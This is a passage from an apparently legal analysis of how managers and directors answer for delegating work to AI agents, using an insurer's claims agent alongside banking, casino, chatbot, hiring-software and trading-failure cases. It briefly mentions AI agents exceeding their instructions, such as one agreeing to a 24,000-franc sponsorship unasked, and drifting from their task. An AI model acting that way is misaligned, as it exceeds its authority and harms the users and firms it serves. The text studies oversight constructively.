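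He also had reasons for doubt. TSB had already moved a few services to the new platform, including its mobile app and cash machines, and had problems with every one. An October 2017 report that Abarca helped write found that testing had missed some of the defects behind these incidents and that recovery had been too slow. SABIS had acknowledged that TSB might not be able to see enough of the risks posed by the subcontractors. Yet Abarca never ensured that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job.

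The PRA fined him £116,600, reduced to £81,620 because he settled early. It did not find that he had been reckless or dishonest. He had been instrumental in postponing the move from November 2017, and TSB had extensive processes around it, including more than 40 reports from outside consultants. None of this made up for the questions he had not asked about the one supplier on which the move depended.

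The claims manager's supply chain has the same structure, with the model's developer in place of SABIS's subcontractors. Suppose the supplier writes that the developer's new model has performed well and that the supplier expects no effect on claims. On the reasoning in Abarca's case, the manager should ask which version the supplier tested, on what kinds of claim and with what results, and whether it checked the developer's figures or only repeated them. If the supplier says testing will finish next week, the manager should follow up then.

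TSB had given up its right to stay on the Lloyds platform and could not realistically go back after the move. An insurer can often restore an agent's previous version or return the claims to people, if somebody has kept those options open. This difference may help the manager, because the easier it is to reverse a mistake quickly, the less assurance a reasonable manager needs beforehand. But that holds only if the manager would also find out about the mistake quickly.

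### Controls that match the risk

Iain Hunter ran Wyelands Bank, a small lender that depended heavily on customers introduced by the Gupta Family Group, an alliance of businesses whose owner also owned the bank. To limit the damage if one borrower fails, a bank must keep its exposure to any group of connected borrowers below a quarter of its capital. Two borrowers are connected if one controls the other, or if financial trouble at one would probably spread to the other. Between May 2017 and December 2018, Wyelands made four sets of unusually large and complex deals. It failed to recognise how many of the companies involved had connections to the Gupta group, and it broke the limit in at least three of the four.

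According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), Hunter had not clearly made anyone responsible for working out which borrowers were connected until March 2019. Several teams looked at whether one company controlled another as part of their other checks, but the bank had no formal procedure for identifying the second kind of connection, or for noticing when borrowers became connected later. Another officer had told Hunter about the problem in writing in September 2017.

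The PRA did not accept the bank's small size as an excuse for simple controls. It said that a small bank that wants to make complex deals must strengthen its controls and expertise to match. The PRA fined Hunter £118,808, and he undertook not to work in any regulated role again. His background counted against him because he had recently been chief risk officer and then chief executive of another bank, so he knew, or should have known, how the limit worked.

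An insurer with three claims handlers and no software engineers would face the same problem if it bought an agent that could pay any claim. It would have to bring in expertise, or limit the agent to small and simple claims until it could supervise more. Controls that were adequate when the agent could pay £500 may be inadequate when somebody raises the limit to £20,000, even if the agent itself hasn't changed.

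Hunter eventually arranged for an external firm to verify the bank's reports to the PRA before he signed them, and he oversaw this process from July 2019. But the firm relied on the bank's list of connected borrowers, which nobody asked it to validate. The list was wrong, so the reports were still wrong. Linklaters' *New SMCR fine* advises managers to give outside consultants clear instructions and to make sure that the information the consultants check against has been validated.

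The same thing could easily happen with an AI agent. Say the insurer hires experienced handlers to review refusals, and shows them the agent's summary of each plumber's report next to its decision. If the agent has misread the report, the refusal will look sensible because the summary contains the same mistake. The reviewers need the original report to catch it.

These two PRA cases carry less legal weight than Pottage's because both men settled, so no tribunal tested the regulator's reasoning. Such cases are also rare. According to JD Supra, the PRA's fine against Hunter was only the third successful action against a senior manager under the conduct rules since 2016, and the second about reasonable steps.

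### What directors must understand for themselves

Some matters are too important for directors to take on trust, even from experts. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), Australia's companies regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), sued the directors of Centro, a shopping centre group. Centro's 2007 accounts classified about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term and left out US$1.75 billion of guarantees given after the financial year ended. These mistakes made the group look much safer than it was. The directors had approved the accounts after the finance staff prepared them and PricewaterhouseCoopers audited them, and neither had raised the errors.

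The Federal Court held that the directors had breached their duty of care. They knew or should have known about the debts and guarantees, so they needed only to read the accounts with that knowledge in mind and ask why the figures did not reflect it. They had to understand the difference between a debt due this year and one due later, but they did not have to be accountants. *ASIC and The Star* (Hanrahan, 2026) quotes Justice John Middleton, who called it a "core, irreducible requirement" that directors take all reasonable steps to be in a position to guide and monitor management. The non-executive directors received no penalty beyond the court's declaration that they had broken the law.

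Under *Healey*, directors could oversee an AI agent without studying how language models work. They would be more likely to breach their duty if they knew from one board paper that the agent could refuse claims without review, and then approved another stating that people checked every refusal, because they could spot that contradiction from what they already knew.

Fifteen years later the same court considered the subject again in ASIC's case against the directors and officers of the casino operator Star Entertainment. The directors argued that their board papers were so long, and often arrived so late, that nobody could reasonably expect them to read everything. Justice Michael Lee rejected the argument because a board can control what management sends it and should insist on papers its members can read and understand.

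Lee then discussed directors who use AI to summarise their papers, although the case did not involve AI. He saw nothing inherently wrong with the practice, but he worried about directors quietly coming to depend on summaries without an agreed policy. Mallesons' *Section 180 in action* quotes him as saying that technology "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment". These remarks were not necessary to the decision, so they do not bind later courts. Still, they suggest that a responsible person who lets one AI system summarise another's failures would have to read at least some of the underlying material.

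### Who was entitled to rely on whom at Star

The main issue at Star was money laundering. Its casinos earned billions from junkets, businesses that bring wealthy gamblers to a casino and often arrange their credit. In November 2017 and February 2018, management asked the board to approve higher credit limits for two junket operators. ASIC argued that the directors should first have asked whether dealing with these men at all put the company's licences at risk.

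The non-executive directors had seen mostly reassuring evidence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Star Decision* recounts that an independent report in 2016 found the company's systems adequate, and that a government compliance review in 2017 also went well. After approving the first increase, the board received a background check stating that one of the operators had reportedly been detained in China over alleged money laundering. The check was in an appendix to a paper in a 235-page pack, and the paper did not draw attention to it. In May 2018 the accounting firm KPMG rated Star's money-laundering risk as high and found that the company had no documented assessment of the risk from junkets. The directors received only a summary, which left out key findings and said management had agreed on a response to each recommendation.

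Lee cleared all seven non-executive directors in March 2026. They could rely on what management told them without verifying it, unless they knew, or would have known with ordinary care, of something that should have made them suspicious. He thought much of ASIC's case depended on hindsight. It was also awkward for ASIC to accuse the executives of keeping information from the board and the board of not acting on it.

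Matt Bekier, the chief executive, and Paula Martin, the chief legal and risk officer, had information that the board lacked. Bekier knew of the deficiencies KPMG had found and had received an email about suspicious cash dealings in the private gaming room of Suncity, the largest junket. He also knew that Star's bank had sent a warning letter about customers using Chinese payment cards to fund gambling, which the card company prohibited, but he did not look into it. Martin had seen a report linking Suncity to criminal enterprises and did not tell the board. She argued, among other things, that she read only emails addressed to her, not those she was copied on, and that her duty was to report to the board only what it asked for. The judge rejected the second argument.

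ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026) summarises the findings against Bekier and Martin. The court later fined Bekier A$700,000 and disqualified him from managing companies for six years. It fined Martin A$400,000 and disqualified her for seven years. Both filed appeals in July, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026), so the law on executives could still change. ASIC accepted the result for the non-executives. AICD's *Star Entertainment Group* reports Lee's warning that clearing them was not an endorsement of their conduct.

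Bekier also tried to rely on the business judgment rule, which protects directors who make an honest and informed business decision that turns out badly. This defence failed over the junkets because, by his own evidence, he had not considered the matter. Corrs quotes the judge's remark that someone who neglects safeguards without considering what they should be "has not made a business judgment". If the claims manager considers the agent's payment limit and chooses £5,000, a court may respect that decision even if £2,000 would have been wiser. A manager who never learns that the supplier's default limit was £50,000 has not made a decision that a court could respect.

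### Statutory protection for reliance

Australia's Corporations Act sets out some of these ideas in two sections. Under section 189, a director may rely on information or advice from an employee whom they believe, on reasonable grounds, to be reliable and competent in the matter, or from a professional adviser or expert acting within their competence. The director must rely on it in good faith and after assessing it independently, taking into account what they know about the company and how complex the company is. If the director meets these conditions, the law presumes that the reliance was reasonable unless a challenger proves otherwise.

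Section 190 concerns powers that a board formally delegates. The starting point is strict, because each director is responsible for what the delegate does with the power as if the board had used it. A director escapes that responsibility only by meeting two conditions:

- The director believed on reasonable grounds "at all times" that the delegate would use the power in line with directors' legal duties and the company's constitution.
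- The director believed, on reasonable grounds and in good faith, that the delegate was reliable and competent, after making proper inquiry if the circumstances called for it.

Neither section fits the claims manager exactly. Both protect directors, and a head of claims often is not one. Section 190 deals with the board's own powers, not with a manager delegating everyday work, and a software supplier's sales team may not be the sort of expert section 189 covers. But the words "at all times" are a useful guide to what reasonable trust in an agent would involve. A manager who has not looked at the agent since the January test may still honestly trust it but no longer have a good reason to.

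### How much checking without a warning?

The authorities agree that a responsible person should choose the delegate carefully, make clear what it may do and who supervises it, get some information from sources other than the delegate, and follow up on signs of trouble.

Choosing a delegate carefully includes checking that it can do the particular work, however well regarded it is. The PRA expected TSB to assess, and later reassess, whether SABIS had the capacity to do the work, even though SABIS was its parent's IT company. A developer's reputation and its model's scores on general tests are likewise little evidence of how an agent will handle a disputed leak under a bath.

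Defining the task may give more control over an AI agent than over a person. Barings had forbidden Leeson to hold risky positions overnight, but he kept the records, so his managers could not tell that he was ignoring the rule. The insurer can build a payment limit into its payment system, where the agent cannot change it. Such permission limits, which restrict what an agent can reach, spend or change, do not depend on the agent's honesty or on anybody understanding its reasoning. However, they cannot stop the agent from wrongly refusing a claim, because a refusal involves no payment.

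Independent information is especially important for refusals. Leeson controlled the records of his own trading, SABIS vouched for its own readiness, and the outside firm at Wyelands relied on the bank's own list. An agent's written explanation of a refusal has the same weakness, and so does a dashboard that the supplier designed. Complaints from customers, payment totals from the finance department and files that a handler has reassessed from scratch are better evidence because none depends on the agent's account.

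The cases differ on what a responsible person must do when nothing seems wrong. Star's non-executives could accept management's word until something aroused suspicion, and the tribunal treated Pottage similarly. The PRA expected Abarca to investigate and challenge his supplier's assurance before relying on it. *Healey* required directors to apply their own knowledge to the accounts even though no expert had raised a concern. The "independent assessment" in section 189 also seems to conflict with the statement in Star that directors may rely on management without verification, but the two are compatible if the assessment means thinking critically about advice rather than repeating the work behind it.

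The facts explain part of the difference, since Abarca had plenty of warnings and might have lost even under the more lenient approach. The responsible person's role also matters. Cornwalls' *Director Reliance on Management* notes that the court in Star examined the executive director's reliance more closely than the non-executives', because he was nearer to daily operations and had direct access to the critical information. It also makes sense to expect more checking of a supplier, which wants to keep the contract, than of a compliance department, whose job is to find fault.

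On each of these points the claims manager is closer to Abarca than to a non-executive at Star. The manager runs the department, has access to the files and bought the agent from a company with an interest in selling more of them. The lenient approach assumes that somebody below will notice a serious problem and has a duty to report it, as Martin did. But an agent that misreads plumbers' reports will not flag its own mistakes, and customers who trust their insurer may accept a refusal without complaining. Unless the manager has arranged for someone to check the agent's decisions, there may be no warning until the harm is large.

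The insurer's non-executive directors are in a better position. If the manager tells them that experienced handlers reassess a sample of refusals each week and have found few errors, they can probably rely on that, even if it later turns out that the handlers stopped in February. The directors would lose that protection if they had also seen complaints triple in the same period and asked no questions about it.

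## Can rules about delegates apply to a delegate that is not a person?

Nick Leeson, Carlos Abarca and the executives of Star all had jobs, money and reputations to lose. An AI agent has none of these, so the threat of a fine or a ban cannot make it careful. It also owes nobody a legal duty, so if it wrongly refuses three hundred claims, it is the insurer that has broken its promises.

The rules on delegation are written for a delegate who can make and break promises. Australian company law lets a board delegate its powers to a committee, a director, an employee or "any other person", and section 190 protects directors who had good reason to trust that delegate. The FCA tells senior managers to delegate only to an appropriate person. American law defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act for another, under the other's control. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang,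 2026) points out that software cannot agree to anything in this sense, so an "AI agent" is not legally an agent.

If rules about delegates do not cover machines, a manager cannot break them by relying on one, but a director who did so probably cannot use the protection of section 190. The UK duty of responsibility in section 66A does not mention delegates. A manager can fail to take reasonable steps to avoid the firm's breach whether the breach came from an employee, a spreadsheet or an AI agent. The FCA could also use its rule that senior managers must control their part of the business effectively, which applies regardless of who does the work. These are inferences from the wording of the rules.

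The comparison with human delegates still works for many practical purposes. The claims agent does a handler's job, may do things nobody intended, and works mostly unobserved. In some ways it is easier to manage than a person, because the insurer can test it on two thousand old claims before using it and can stop every copy at once. The comparison fails where the earlier cases relied on the delegate's own duties, such as Paula Martin's duty to tell Star's board what she knew.

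### A tool that somebody chose

The fullest account of the English position is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The Taskforce is a government-backed group of lawyers chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior judge responsible for civil justice. It published the final version on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement is not legally binding, but Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, notes that courts have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

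According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), nobody can be vicariously liable for AI because it has no legal personality. Vicarious liability makes one person, usually an employer, pay for a wrong committed by another, and a machine cannot commit a wrong in the legal sense. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

Suppose a human handler carelessly tells a policyholder that it is safe to turn the electricity back on after a leak, and the policyholder gets a shock. The insurer is liable for the handler's negligence even if its managers did everything right. If the claims agent gives the same advice, the law treats the agent as the insurer's tool, so a policyholder suing for negligence has to find a person or company that was careless. The dispute is then about how people chose, limited and supervised the agent. *UKJT says English law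 already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), from the Society for Computers and Law, lists some of the Taskforce's examples of carelessness: choosing an unsuitable tool, doing no due diligence, testing it poorly and failing to supervise it.

Strangely, this could leave the insurer with less liability for an agent than for an employee. But the insurer must still pay valid claims whether or not anybody was careless. Some other duties, such as an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work, are "non-delegable", meaning that whoever owes them is responsible for their performance no matter who, or what, does the work. If the insurer's agent scheduled its repair crews dangerously, the insurer would probably be liable for their injuries even if it had chosen and supervised the agent well. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) raises the possibility that the insurer could then recover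 a contribution from the developer.

Replacing human handlers with an AI agent changes much less for the claims manager personally than for the insurer. The insurer, as the employer, was vicariously liable for its human handlers, while the manager answered only for their own choices and supervision, as they would with an agent. The precedents about delegates therefore fit the responsible person better than they fit the firm.

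A claimant may also have trouble proving causation. The Law Gazette reports the Taskforce's warning that "liability gaps" could emerge over decisions by autonomous systems. Normally a claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's breach. If a developer's poor training, a supplier's bad instructions and an insurer's lack of supervision all contributed to an injury, the claimant may be unable to show this for any of them. English courts sometimes accept proof that a breach "materially contributed" to the damage, mainly in cases about industrial disease and medical negligence. The Taskforce sees no reason in principle why they could not do the same in cases about AI.

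According to Pinsent Masons, the Taskforce also thinks that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes while operating autonomously. But the deployer can be at fault too. Even if the developer were liable for a faulty model, the FCA could still ask why the claims manager went four months without a report on refusals. The Taskforce also warns that professionals could be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have.

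The problem is harsher in criminal law. Mukherjee and Chang describe a 2018 case in which an Uber self-driving test car killed someone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators had found that the driver was distracted, so the charge was not arbitrary. But because a machine cannot be prosecuted, the person closest to it is an obvious target, even if others had more influence over what it did.

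### Whose knowledge counts when software makes the deal

Courts often need to establish what somebody knew, which is difficult when software acted alone. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own program made about 98% of the trades that kept the market supplied with buyers and sellers. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but overlooked changes that the program needed. As a result, the program could no longer receive prices from other exchanges, and few orders remained on Quoine's exchange.

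Maxime Boonen, the director of the trading firm B2C2, had programmed its software with a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, so that it would always have a price to use, even in an empty market. On 19 April, Quoine's exchange calculated that two customers who had borrowed to trade might not repay their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price it could find, which was Boonen's fallback, about 250 times the normal rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether in thirteen trades. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

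Under Singapore law, a court can undo a contract if one side knew that the other was making a fundamental mistake about its terms, or in some cases if it should have known and behaved unconscionably. But no human on either side knew these trades were taking place. Four of the five judges held that the relevant state of mind was that of the programmer, Boonen. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he had set out to exploit such a mistake. They found that he had not, and that he had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The trades therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them.

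The majority considered what Boonen knew when he wrote the program, as well as anything that the programmer "or the person running the algorithm" learned before the contract was made. If B2C2 had discovered the fault on the exchange and left its software running to profit from it, the result could have been different.

It also made no difference that nobody had known about the individual trades, because both sides had chosen a system that gave them no chance to review a deal before it became binding. The judges drew on a 2007 English case in which insurers had let brokers use software that issued policies automatically, and those policies bound the insurers even before they knew about them. An insurer whose agent offers a settlement could expect to be bound in the same way if the customer accepts.

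Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He noted that B2C2 realised something had gone badly wrong as soon as it looked at the trades the next morning, and emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". He would have asked what B2C2 would have thought if it had known the circumstances when the trades happened. He thought a court should be able to undo a trade if both sides would have recognised a fundamental mistake at once and undoing the trade would hurt nobody else. The majority considered it artificial to imagine people inspecting trades that both sides had agreed to leave to machines.

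The majority's approach depends on B2C2's software being deterministic, which they defined as always producing the same output from the same input. They treated this as equivalent to doing only what its programmer had told it to do, and for Boonen's software the two were equivalent. An agent built on a language model can have the first property without the second. A developer could remove all randomness from the model, so that it gave the same answer every time it read a particular claim, but nobody would have written a rule to produce that answer. A court could not trace the refusal back to a line of code, and from there to what its author knew. It would find a developer that trained the model for general use, a supplier that wrote its instructions, and an insurer that connected it to the claims system, none of which decided that the agent should misread plumbers' reports.

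The trial judge expected that the law would have to develop to deal with a computer with "a mind of its own", but part of the majority's reasoning could still help. They said programmers need not predict the future, and that it is enough to know about a type of mistake without knowing its details. For a claims agent, a court could therefore ask whether the people who kept it running knew, or should have known, that it was making this type of error. Mance's approach is easier to transfer because it does not involve the code. A court would ask whether an experienced handler who saw the refusal would have known immediately that it was wrong. Both approaches are analogies, since *Quoine* was about whether contracts were valid, not whether anyone had supervised software properly.

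### The chatbot and the screening software

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after his grandmother's death, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

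The tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked the chatbot's answer against another page of the same site.

The tribunal also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate. The decision offers little guidance on what reasonable care would have involved, because the airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked. As a small-claims ruling, it also does not bind other courts. It mainly shows that a deployer may lose if it blames the software and offers no evidence of its own precautions.

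In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, Derek Mobley sued the supplier of software that screens job applicants instead of the employers that used it. He alleges that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than a hundred jobs, and that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. American discrimination law covers employers' agents as well as employers, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed his claim that Workday was an agent to proceed. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. The judge did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited people.

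The "agent" in this ruling is Workday, a company with assets and legal duties, not its software, so the case fits the ordinary law on delegates better than it first appears to. The ruling also adds a possible defendant without releasing the employers. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the court ruled this way partly to avoid loopholes in liability, and the federal agency that enforces discrimination law supported Mobley's argument. It is uncertain whether a court would treat a supplier of claims software the same way, because the ruling depends on how these statutes define an employer.

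No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated. In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40 who choose to join it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that on 22 June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law. The latest step listed in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* is her refusal on 6 July to let Workday appeal immediately against her ruling that job applicants can bring "disparate impact" claims over age. Such claims allege that a practice harms one group more than others, whatever its purpose. They suit software well because nobody has to prove what the software, or anyone else, intended.

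### California's rule against blaming the machine

California has answered Air Canada's argument in a statute, AB 316, which has applied since the start of 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot plead that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Yao (2026) describes the law in *Acting with AI* as barring autonomy as a standalone defence.

AB 316 does not make a deployer liable for everything its agent does, because the person suing must still prove the ordinary elements of a claim, which in negligence include a failure to take reasonable care. The Act also expressly preserves other defences, including arguments about causation and foreseeability, and lets a defendant present evidence that someone else was at fault. A Californian insurer could therefore argue that a ceiling would have collapsed even if its agent had approved the repair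 on time, or that the supplier had concealed a faulty update.

Foreseeability could bring back the excluded excuse that "the model did it by itself" in a similar form, "nobody could have foreseen that the model would do this". Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, treats foreseeability as the main obstacle to claims over AI harm and proposes that courts assess it at a more general level. Particular failures may be unpredictable, but everyone knows that AI systems sometimes pursue something other than what people wanted. Yao accepts that this can establish a duty to take care, but objects that it does not help to divide the blame among several companies. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, questions the assumption that AI is too novel for tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) and notes that human decisions are imperfect too.

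It is difficult to decide how generally to describe a harm. Every harm is foreseeable if the description is "the agent makes mistakes", so the requirement excludes nothing, while no harm is foreseeable if the description is as narrow as "the agent misreads the word 'gradual' in reports from one firm of plumbers". A sensible description is one that a manager could act on. For example, a manager who foresees that an update may change which claims the agent refuses can have a sample of refusals checked after each update, which would also catch the misreading of the plumbers' reports.

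Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) go further in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They argue that every deployer should know about this kind of harm from published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions, so unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk and cannot be an excuse. In their view, a responsible director could not authorise an agent without some way to limit and withdraw its authority. California raised a similar question about developers when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The claim is at an early stage.

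### Proposals for a better fit

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School describe AI programs as agents that act for people and create risks but have no intentions. Much of the law depends on intention, so a program's harmful act might fall outside it, and firms might reduce their liability by replacing people with machines. Ayres and Balkin would hold programs to objective standards, such as reasonable care, so that nobody gets a lower duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. In practice, this means holding the people who design, deploy and use the programs to those standards.

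The UK offence of failing to prevent fraud applies only if an employee or other associated person commits a fraud. If the claims agent began wrongly telling customers that their policies excluded burst pipes, and nobody had instructed it to or knew, there would probably be no offence, although the customers would lose as much money as if a person had defrauded them. Ayres and Balkin's proposal would help most with rules like this, and less with the reasonable steps test, which is already objective. It also leaves unclear whether an agent should be compared with a reasonable handler on average or on each mistake. An agent might make half as many mistakes as human handlers but include some that no handler would ever make.

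Yao's "Reasonable Agent Standard" moves attention to the design of the agent and the way people interact with it. One of its motivating cases is a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Under Yao's standard, a reasonably designed agent has four features:

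- It gets confirmation before any action that is irreversible, affects third parties, or has serious financial or legal consequences.
- It shows its sources and how uncertain it is when somebody may rely on its advice.
- It checks periodically that it is still pursuing what the user asked for.
- It keeps records of instructions, actions and approvals that nobody can secretly alter.

Requiring these features is attractive because a court can check whether they exist without judging how well a model reasons. But a feature can exist and do little, and Yao concedes that users may get used to clicking "confirm". The first requirement is also very broad. Every refused claim affects a third party and has legal consequences, so the requirement, applied literally, would make a person confirm every refusal, including the thousands that are correct. The water-damage agent would then only make recommendations.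 An insurer might reasonably choose this, but it is a lot to demand of every deployer.

Yao's legal analogies may also excuse users too easily. An employer is not normally liable for what an employee does on a "frolic", a substantial departure from work for the employee's own purposes. Yao compares this to an agent that replaces the user's goal with another, and would hold the developer, not the user, liable for a defective design. This may be fair to the vulnerable user in the companion-chatbot case Yao discusses, who never asked for the harmful conversation. It is harder to justify for an insurer that runs an agent for profit and could have noticed the change. An agent has no private purposes, and supervision is meant largely to detect when it drifts from its task.

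Mukherjee and Chang would use three features of an AI system as evidence about the humans responsible for it. The system's goals would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safeguards for the standard of care. A map of the people, companies and AI systems involved would then help a court divide the blame. Some scholars would instead make AI systems legal persons that carry insurance to pay their victims, but this could give the people behind the systems a new way to avoid liability.

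Applied to the insurer, this method would treat the agent's refusals as evidence of the insurer's intentions if somebody had configured the agent to minimise payouts. If the agent had marked many of the refusals as doubtful and nobody had arranged to see the marks, that would be evidence that the insurer could have foreseen the harm. The method is weaker when the agent behaves in a way that no one chose. If the agent misreads plumbers' reports, the mistake is little evidence of anybody's intent, and an insurer that bought the model had no part in training it. The inquiry also takes place after the harm, so hindsight could distort it.

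Mukherjee and Chang note that Roman law did not recognise enslaved people as legal persons, but let them trade with a fund that the master provided. The master was generally liable only up to the value of the fund, unless he had ordered the transaction. A deployer today has no such protection. Limiting the claims agent to payments of £5,000 reduces the damage it can do, but does not cap what the insurer owes for claims the agent refuses.

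Blycha and colleagues would have the responsible person do more of the work before the agent acts. Under their "Autonomy Under Law Architecture", an independent registry would link every agent to an identifiable person or company. Each agent would carry legal instructions that software can read, and the system would check the agent's actions against them as it worked. This approach, which they call "judgment written in advance", suits an agent that decides faster than anybody could review, and it would produce clear evidence of what the responsible person had authorised.

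Even if the technology works, rules written in advance can fail when the system gets the facts wrong. An agent told to refuse a claim only if the policy excludes the damage could still refuse claims for burst pipes that it had misread as gradual leaks. The manager's duty also continues after the rules are written. However good the instructions, a manager could still breach section 66A by ignoring complaints about how the agent was applying them. Blycha and colleagues list drafting and remaining common-law liability among the limits of their design, and testing it in practice is still an open question.

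## What oversight has the law already required of fast automated systems?

Trading firms have long used software that places orders faster than anyone can review them, and regulators have written detailed rules for supervising it. The rules bind brokers and investment firms, so an insurer that uses an AI agent to handle claims does not have to follow them. They are still the most developed example of law that sets out in advance how to control such software. Two expensive failures show how regulators judge the results.

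### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, a router, split large orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how Knight changed the router in July 2012 so that customers could join a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange.

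Knight meant the new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg filled a large order by sending small ones, and it was built to stop once the large order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the code that kept count, which broke this stop, and did not test Power Peg afterwards.

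Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

Between about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, staff did not generally read them, and nobody acted on them.

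When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending small orders long after it had filled the customers' large orders. It made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks in roughly 45 minutes while processing 212 of these customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

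Senior staff could see a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But the limit was not linked to the router, and the monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms. The router kept trading while technicians looked for the fault. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

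The SEC applied its market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of trading directly on exchanges. Under this rule, as under a reasonable steps test, the precautions matter and not only the loss. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate way to compare the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it, and no firm-wide limit that would block further orders automatically. Knight also lacked guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the installation or a procedure for monitoring the emails could have prevented the episode.

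Knight had reviewed its controls more than once. Its compliance staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on leftover test data. It fixed that problem but did not consider whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

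The rule also requires the chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC treated this as a breach by the firm, even though the wording was a drafting mistake that the chief executive had not noticed. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid $12 million, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

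### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's 2024 notice, the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for the dollar value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion.

The trader checked the size of the order, but in a field that relied on an outside price feed. The feed was down, so the software used minus one as the price and displayed minus 58 million, which was the number the trader expected apart from the minus sign.

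A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's notice, 65 of them concerned hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader dismissed all at once by clicking "Override soft warnings" without reading to the end of the list. A warning about the order's total size was at the bottom and said only that the total was unavailable. A final box did show that about $196 billion of the order was still going ahead, and the trader clicked "OK". People often click through warnings, and both regulators criticised the design for making this so easy.

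The FCA's figures show how much of the order each group of automatic controls stopped:

| What happened to the order | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped part of it at entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected part of it because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended part of it after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
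| The rest remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trader noticed something wrong at 9:07, eleven minutes after the warnings appeared, and cancelled the order at 9:10. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and a European share index had dropped just over 4% from its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million, and could have lost far more if the algorithm had not been spreading the sales over the whole day.

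The staff assigned to watch for such orders did not stop any part of this one. The usual desk was on leave. The desk covering for it received 284 alerts about oversized orders and passed none of them on. It was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market and checked the newswires for the cause. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

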